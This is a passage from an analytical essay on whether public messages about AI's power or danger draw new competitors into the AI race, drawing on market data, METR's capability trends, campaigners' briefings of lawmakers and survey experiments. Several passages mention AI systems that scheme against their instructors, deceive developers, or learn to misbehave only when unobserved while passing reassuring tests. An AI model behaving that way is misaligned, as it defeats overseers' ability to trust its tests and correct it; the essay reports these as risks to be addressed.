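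This is useful testimony from someone who had reason to watch for the effect and would have been embarrassed to find it. But West wrote only 25 days after publication, which is little time for an investor to read a paper, change strategy, and close a deal. He also acknowledged that the people who contacted him weren't a random sample. West wrote that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, probably thinks his own information is better, but in that case the paper wouldn't have influenced him much anyway.

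### Could Nvidia's share price have shown the effect?

West added that anyone can invest in publicly traded companies, and that he hadn't noticed a jump in Nvidia's share price when the paper came out. He would have been surprised by a meaningful effect, but said it was hard to tell. Much of the money spent on training AI goes to Nvidia's chips, so its share price is a sensible place to look. But the price moves so much for other reasons that only an enormous effect would be visible.

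TradingPedia (2025) gives Nvidia's market value the day before publication as $2.83 trillion. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* puts the volatility of its shares at 56% a year, measured over the 150 trading days to 11 July 2025. Volatility grows with the square root of time, and a year has about 252 trading days, so the typical daily move was

56.23% / √252 ≈ 3.5%

That period includes the sharp fall after DeepSeek's R1, which could exaggerate the size of an ordinary day's move. However, the closing prices in StatMuse's *nvidia stock price in mar 2025* (2025) give almost the same result for early March. The typical daily move over six days was 3.4%, and the shares lost more than 5% on two of them.

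A common standard for a visible effect is twice the typical move, which random fluctuations exceed about one time in 20.

| Time allowed for investors to react | Typical move | Twice the typical move | Change in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trading day | 3.5% | 7.1% | $200 billion |
| 5 trading days | 7.9% | 15.8% | $450 billion |
| 18 trading days, up to West's comment | 15.0% | 30.1% | $850 billion |

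Suppose the paper had persuaded investors to put an extra $1 billion into frontier AI. By Cottier's estimate, that is about 20 times what OpenAI spent on computing to develop GPT-3. If all of it had gone to Nvidia and raised the company's value by the same amount, the share price would have risen by 0.035%, a hundredth of its typical daily move. So a message could bring a serious competitor into the race without a detectable effect on Nvidia's share price.

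The timing also made Nvidia's share price a poor test of the effect of METR's paper. The day before the paper came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's new chips, and the shares fell by 3.4%. *Nvidia shares fall following new AI chip announcements* (Teng, 2025) attributes the fall to worries about tariffs, which had led investors to sell technology shares in general. The price on 19 March could still have reflected the chip announcement and the tariff worries as well as the paper.

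Even an announcement that is clearly about Nvidia's future can leave its share price almost unchanged. In March 2026 the company forecast a $1 trillion revenue opportunity from AI through 2027. *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (Roshan, 2026) reports that the shares rose 1.7%, then fell 0.4% early the next day. Investors may have already expected the forecast, doubted it, or been worried about something else.

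By late 2026 the test was harder still. Webull, a broker, gives Nvidia's market value on 6 November as $4.50 trillion, and V-Lab's *NVIDIA Corp GARCH Volatility Analysis* (2026), from New York University, predicted about the same volatility as in 2025. A message now has to add about $320 billion in one day to stand out. Some news does clear that bar. When Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive that month, its value rose by more than $950 billion in a day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was reporting public trading data.)

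So the lack of a jump in the share price rules out only a huge effect, which nobody had much reason to expect from a research paper. West's conversations with investors are better evidence.

Averaging Nvidia's price moves over many publications would make smaller effects detectable, because random moves partly cancel out. With 30 publications, the noise in the average falls by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. An average same-day effect of $37 billion on Nvidia's market value would then be detectable, but that is still far more than it costs to start a laboratory.

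### Do investors still change their minds?

Andrews and Farboodi ran a pooled test of this kind, using the 30 model releases and the prices of US government bonds. They chose bonds because a share price depends on both how much profit investors expect and how much they value money in the future. A bond pays a fixed sum, so its price mainly reflects how much investors value future money. People have a reason to trade government bonds if they think AI will transform the economy or kill everyone, but no particular reason if they only think it will make a few companies rich.

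They found that yields, the annual returns on the bonds, fell around the releases. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. To check that this wasn't chance, they compared the release dates with randomly chosen ones. The fall was statistically significant only for releases after which users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, expected AGI sooner.

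If investors had all made up their minds about AI, a new model wouldn't have moved one of the largest markets in the world. The result is evidence against complete saturation up to the end of 2025. It's less clear what investors came to believe. In the simplest theory, people who expect to become much richer or to die soon have less reason to save, so yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi suggest several reasons why yields might fall. For example, investors might expect slower growth in consumption, or expect the gains to go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy bonds. The data don't show which explanation is right. Because model releases are demonstrations or products, the study also doesn't show that an essay could have the same effect.

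An essay seemed to move the stock market in February 2026. Citrini Research, which publishes a popular financial newsletter, posted a scenario set in 2028 in which AI agents replace office workers, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by 38%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The week the AI scare turned real* that the Dow Jones index dropped by 1.66% the next day and that software companies were hit especially hard. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

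The fall in software shares fits the essay's content as well as its date, which makes the connection more believable. But an economist at Bank of America compared the sell-off to a bank run started by a false rumour. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to, whether or not they believe the rumour. Investors who thought the essay was nonsense could have sold for the same reason, so the fall doesn't show how many investors the essay convinced.

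The Citrini essay's message that AI is a big deal reached investors with a vast amount of money in a single day. Their visible reaction was to sell shares in the software companies likely to lose out, which is also different from entering the AI race. The essay could have helped AI developers indirectly if some of that money moved to them, but the reports don't show that it did.

### How far has the belief spread by late 2026?

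The evidence that the belief is already widespread is strongest for people who control large budgets. Teng reported that in March 2025 analysts expected the biggest cloud and internet companies to spend $371 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than 7,000 times what OpenAI spent on computing for GPT-3. By October 2026 Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion, about twice its value when METR published its paper, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) reported that the company had announced the largest share buyback in history. The executives who buy these chips are unlikely to learn from an essay that AI is worth taking seriously.

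Investors also publish importance messages themselves. In January, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay, *2026*, in which it wrote, "AGI is here, now." Its website now also has an essay called *The Coming ASI Era* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Ordinary readers have heard the message too. The AI executive Matt Shumer wrote an essay comparing early 2026 to the weeks before the pandemic reached the United States, and it had 85 million views by the end of February.

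Businesses were acting on the belief by then. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced he was cutting 40% of its staff and told shareholders that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company. Large insurers such as Allianz and Travelers have disclosed big savings from AI, according to the head of a start-up that sells it to insurers. None of these companies entered the race by adopting AI, but their spending gives developers more revenue and gives potential entrants evidence of demand.

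But people who agree that AI matters can still disagree about what it is worth. Nvidia lost roughly a quarter of its value, well over $1 trillion, between early October and 6 November. In February, many banks and economists called the Citrini scenario overblown. Morgan Stanley expected new kinds of job to appear, and Citadel Securities pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. Their economists already accepted that AI would be an important technology, but they disputed how fast and how completely it would change the economy.

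Researchers have also been more doubtful than the spending suggests. In a survey discussed in a reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, 76% of experts thought the current approach was unlikely to lead to AGI. The reply points out that many of them could still have put the chance above 10%. By the entry rule, a 10% chance is plenty if the prize is worth trillions. This makes it hard to say what share of capable actors is "convinced", because someone who expects an attempt at AGI to fail could still have good reason to fund it.

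Some opinions have also changed recently. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers how expectations shifted this year. The evidence it discusses includes a surge in AI revenue and METR's graph. The podcast's listeners have followed the subject for years and are among the people least likely to need another message, so if their forecasts still change, most other people's probably can too.

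### Who is left to persuade?

Two participants in the discussion where West commented thought most people were still unconvinced. One of them, Benjamin Todd, said he was writing about AGI for the wider world because most people hadn't heard the arguments that it could come soon. The other thought this was also true of most of the people who might take the most important actions, and that forecasts grounded in data had already drawn the attention of people in government. Both wanted to spread the message, which gave them a motive to think it could still change minds, just as the moderator in 2020 had a motive to think it couldn't.

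They may also have been thinking of a different belief from the one that has spread so widely. "AI matters" can mean that AI will be a very large industry, or that it will determine who holds power. The second meaning is much closer to the belief that makes people race. West draws the same distinction by contrasting a hundredfold rise in revenue with a totalitarian state.

The formula gives very different answers for the two beliefs. Suppose that 95% of 1,000 capable actors think AI will be a huge industry, but only 20% think it will decide who holds power. That leaves 50 actors who could still be convinced about the industry and 800 who could be convinced about power. With p and q as before, a message about power brings in 0.4 entrants, 16 times as many as one about the industry. These shares are invented, and nobody has published a survey of the people who could afford to enter. But the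 example shows why the success of AI companies doesn't by itself make every claim about AI's importance harmless.

The chance of entering, q, also depends on what a person expects from AI. Someone who expects a huge industry can profit by buying shares or funding a start-up, without building a frontier model, but someone who expects AI to decide who holds power may feel they need their own. This applies most strongly to governments. The American commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, for example, wanted the United States to acquire AGI first, regardless of how much money they thought it would make.

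Most of the influential people who aren't yet convinced are therefore likely to be in governments, or among investors large enough to finance a whole laboratory. There aren't many of them, and some would be very hard to convince. But convincing one could matter more than having reached thousands of smaller investors, so the number of people who have already heard the message is a poor measure of saturation.

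### The chart that investors now cite

Published capability trends such as METR's now play part of the role that scaling laws played in 2020. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which doesn't show how useful the model will be. METR's trend shows how quickly models are taking on longer pieces of paid work. It doesn't show what those models cost to train, and engineers can't use it as a guide to building them, but investors can use it to estimate what a future model might be worth. That makes it much more specific than a claim that AI is important.

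A working month is around 10,000 minutes, 200 times the 50-minute time horizon that METR measured in early 2025. If time horizons double every seven months, a simple extrapolation has them reaching a month after between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years. This matches METR's forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

Progress has since been faster. METR updated its estimates in January 2026, adding more long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the update, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. It forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and can't grow as quickly. METR has also reported early results in which AI agents completed coding tasks that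 would take a person weeks.

Sequoia told start-up founders that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on," it is the performance of agents on long tasks, and it cited METR's seven-month doubling time. Starting from about 30 minutes of reliable work, Sequoia projected that agents would handle a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Investors had already bet on trends of this general kind through Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, but Sequoia named METR's curve, nine months after West reported seeing no rush.

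Statisticians have since found a problem with reading the curve as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR had assumed that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An investor who saw models improve quickly on the shorter tasks could have expected too much progress on the longer ones, though the rapid growth in time horizons since then suggests that the added difficulty hasn't slowed developers much.

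Sequoia's advice also fits what West had noticed about venture capitalists. In its essay, Sequoia encourages founders to build agents for fields such as medicine, law and recruiting, and leaves improving the underlying models to "the research labs", so it doesn't call for new frontier developers. But start-ups that build agents on other companies' models have to pay to use them, so some of the money that Sequoia's readers raise will reach the laboratories as revenue. A capability trend can therefore speed up the existing competitors without adding a new one.

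## Does it help to speak of danger and not only of power?

METR published its curve of AI progress as a measurement, and Sequoia used it to tell founders what to bet on. A writer worried about this kind of use could add a warning that AI is dangerous as well as powerful. People concerned about AI risk have disagreed since at least 2017 about whether such warnings help.

### The objection from 2017

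A critic of the argument for keeping AI out of the mainstream replied at the time that advocates were mostly spreading awareness of the risk, not of the capability, and that nobody knew whether political leaders who understood the risk would race or cooperate. The critic thought speaking up would probably lead to more safety research, because research funding depends on public opinion more directly than an arms race does, and saw no reason to give up that likely benefit to avoid a speculative harm.

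Another participant answered with the example of the nuclear arms race, which atomic scientists had warned about and failed to prevent, but admitted that a single case proves little. The example also can't show that warnings start a race, because the scientists began their public campaign after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union already knew that the bomb worked. Their failure suggests that warnings may not stop a race that has begun.

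As the most extreme version of the argument, the same participant suggested educating only AGI researchers about the risk. That would have kept the message from investors and generals. But researchers are among the people best able to start a laboratory, and some of those who took the warnings most seriously started one.

A third person thought the dispute was fantasy because they believed, wrongly as it turned out, that a small internet community couldn't change how the public saw AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article about the field's recent turn towards the public, safety advocates worked in private for years, partly because they feared starting a race to superintelligence. Meanwhile, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller and helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

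### Which messages does Karnofsky want people to spread?

Karnofsky thinks that spreading messages about AI is worthwhile, but that calling AI "dangerous" tends to imply it is "powerful and important". In his view, a vague warning can therefore lead people to adopt the competition frame, just as a hopeful forecast can.

Karnofsky would therefore rather people didn't say, without further explanation, that powerful AI is coming and matters enormously. He feels the same about claims that AI is dangerous which don't explain how, or which mention only the risks that are easiest to grasp. People who misunderstand the danger may also relax too soon. He imagines a series of alarming incidents, after which developers train their systems to behave better and everyone decides the problem is solved, though the systems have learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch or stop them.

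He wants people to hear that AI could turn against everyone, including those who build it. This gives listeners a reason not to hurry, because a system that might defeat its own makers, unlike a weapon that is merely powerful, is not worth having first. He also wants people to know that reassuring test results could mislead, just as the cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while he was doping. He wants developers to have to show that a system is safe before they release it.

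Karnofsky thinks the listener should end up able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which usually takes repeated conversations with someone they trust. He is wary of viral posts and slogans.

Karnofsky bases this advice on his experience and reasoning rather than tests, and Altman is a counterexample. Altman had recommended *Superintelligence*, which contains the message Karnofsky favours, but he still proposed a laboratory because he thought nobody could stop AI.

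### What did lawmakers do when they heard the warning?

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes an attempt to deliver such a message in person. She works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

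García Martínez first showed lawmakers a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and she let them read through the signatures. When campaigners make the claim on their own authority, lawmakers ask how AI could cause extinction, and the campaigners have to prove it. She then explained that developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so they don't really understand how the systems work. She also used research showing that some models can scheme against the people instructing them. Finally, she asked why AI companies shouldn't have to demonstrate safety in advance, as the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft do.

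Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools such as ChatGPT for simple tasks. The belief that AI will be enormously powerful was therefore far from universal among British lawmakers in 2025. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too risky, its board would step in. She had to persuade many of them that AI was powerful before they could take the danger seriously, and that is the step that worries Karnofsky.

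One in three went on to support ControlAI's campaign publicly, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had at first told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. By mid-2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign. In Canada, a single ControlAI adviser persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a similar statement and prompted a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence.

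This is a campaigner's account of her own work, and lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. She judged the meetings by public support, introductions and offers to host events, because politicians are usually polite to visitors. Her list of responses that made briefings difficult doesn't include a wish for Britain to build superintelligence first, which counts a little against Karnofsky's story. But most of these lawmakers had no power to start an AI project, and ControlAI gave them something else to do.

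The head of a European think tank who briefs more senior officials had a less encouraging year. In 2026 the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos alarmed governments, and the think tank head concedes that the model may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than all campaign groups combined. But officials mostly worried about hacking, not about losing control of AI. The European Union responded with a push for technological sovereignty, while safety seemed to fall even lower on its list of priorities. Europe had other reasons to want its own AI, so the warnings may not have caused the push, but they don't seem to have prevented it.

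### What have experiments with wording found?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described harms it already causes, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

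Concern doesn't always lead to action. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* set out a plan to test eight conditions in Britain and the United States. In its British trial, released in March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and scored how willing each message made them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), that psychological barriers make it hard for most people to act on the threat of extinction.

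ControlAI won lawmakers' support with a warning about extinction, the message that did worst in this trial. This may be because the lawmakers had 45 minutes with an expert, a list of famous signatories and a specific request, while trial participants had a short text. The audience may also matter, since a politician can act on extinction risk more easily than a voter can.

In a smaller pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. These results are less impressive than they look, since people who have just read a persuasive text may say it changed their minds because they think the researcher hopes it did.

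Polls on the race with China seem to conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a competition. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Many Americans apparently want both leadership and safety, and put safety first when a pollster makes them choose.

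The wording of the question matters too, but not enough to reverse the result. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support for federal oversight among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The least popular version, about national-security testing of the most capable models, may have scored lowest because of the policy it described rather than its mention of national security.

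None of these studies measured whether a message made anyone more willing to fund or build AI. They surveyed members of the public about their worries and the rules they wanted, and hardly any of those people could enter the race.

### A race game with a known risk

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closer by having people compete in a simulated race. They paired 338 participants as rival companies, and each player chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units of money, or the two split the prize if they were level.

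A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and players knew it. The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
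|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60% and 90%, both players do best if both stay safe. But even at 90%, a player who expects the rival to be unsafe throughout earns more by being unsafe too.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe choices, but the rival's last move did. When the two players were level and a player had just chosen to be safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, since the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

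The findings about rivals came from analyses that the researchers hadn't planned, so they need confirming. The players were online recruits, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. With those reservations, the game suggests that telling competitors about a bigger danger may not slow them down if they can see their rivals taking risks.

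### How much restraint has followed?

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), another Transformer article. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is very close to what the caution frame recommends.

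Advocates probably deserve some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers test their systems for "scheming", a term from AI safety research, so ideas from that field evidently reached its drafters. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares in February 2026 and had introduced his own AI bill by July. But he had been attacking the power of billionaires for decades, so he may have needed little persuading.

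A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 has a clearer link to the warnings. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the suit cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. The case hasn't restrained anyone yet, but it couldn't take this form if those leaders had kept quiet.

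Some people inside the industry also want restraint. More than 1,100 AI workers from nearly a dozen companies signed a petition asking the United States to support international tools for pacing AI development, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. These workers already knew how powerful AI was and still asked for a slower pace.

Local opposition to data centres is the largest measurable obstacle to AI, and the one least related to warnings about superintelligence. It stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Residents objected mainly to noise, water use, electricity bills and spoiled landscapes. By comparison, about 300 people came to the biggest protest that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction risk, had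 ever held. But developers can build elsewhere, so stalling a project doesn't necessarily slow AI by the same amount.

Britain's AI bill has stalled even though lawmakers backed ControlAI, and the European Union has delayed and cut back parts of its AI Act. So far, bills and petitions are a small restraint compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending, though one strong law could quickly change that.

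### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think that warnings help the industry. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) says that some of the people who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race justifies aggressive investment and helps companies shape the rules in their favour. Its example is Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan. But Stargate's backers justified it by the need to stay competitive, so it is better evidence about race talk than about warnings of extinction.

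Lawmakers raised the same suspicion with García Martínez, who called it a fair concern. She replied that scientists with no company to promote give the same warnings, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely. Some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made nearly the opposite accusation, dismissing efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", as quoted in Transformer. If warnings were simply good advertising for AI, one of its best-known investors should welcome them. Warnings could still benefit the largest laboratories, which can afford to comply with rules that might put a start-up out of business.

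An honest warning about AI can still attract investors. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) accepts that the advocates' fears are genuine but argues that the advocates still inspired OpenAI and other leading laboratories. He expects them to repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he thinks the government will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century.

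The American commission that called for an AGI project fits his prediction, though its members were thinking mainly about China. The bills in Congress don't fit it as well, because several lawmakers who accept that AI could be extremely dangerous want the power to block it. A government could also restrict AI while building it, just as the United States tightly regulates nuclear technology while building nuclear weapons.

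People within the safety movement make similar criticisms. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency of some people to produce the opposite of what they say they want. The reply *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that most cases have ordinary causes. If so, advocates can try to fix those causes, for example by choosing their words better.

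### What can a careful writer do?

The best-supported advice is to state a remedy along with the danger, although the support comes mostly from experience. Ngo has argued that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because people put their energy into things like founding new laboratories. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which reports an earlier survey experiment, concludes that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the policy trade-offs. ControlAI asked for a particular kind of regulation, and a third of the lawmakers agreed. At the two higher risk levels in the race game, staying safe was worthwhile only if the rival also stayed safe, so a useful remedy should give competitors some assurance that others will hold back too. Telling people to be careful doesn't give that assurance, but an inspection scheme or a pause that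 takes effect only if everyone joins might.

Proposing a remedy also gives frightened readers something lawful to do. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. He had written online about the existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action.

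Choosing an audience is harder, because the governments best able to restrain AI can also build it. Legislators who can demand safety tests but can't order a crash programme seem a safer first audience than the national-security officials Karnofsky worries about. In a private briefing, the speaker can also correct a listener who starts talking about beating China, which isn't possible in a viral essay. For a general audience, the British trial suggests starting with harms that people can already see.

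Writers can leave out most technical detail without weakening the warning. García Martínez found that a dense pitch might persuade lawmakers during a meeting, but they soon forgot it. She could explain why AI could be dangerous without a training recipe or a forecast of returns. Experiments in which models deceive their developers are useful evidence because they show a failure that no buyer wants. A chart of rising capabilities also supports the warning, but it helps investors decide what to fund. Officials who need such figures to write rules can ask for them privately.
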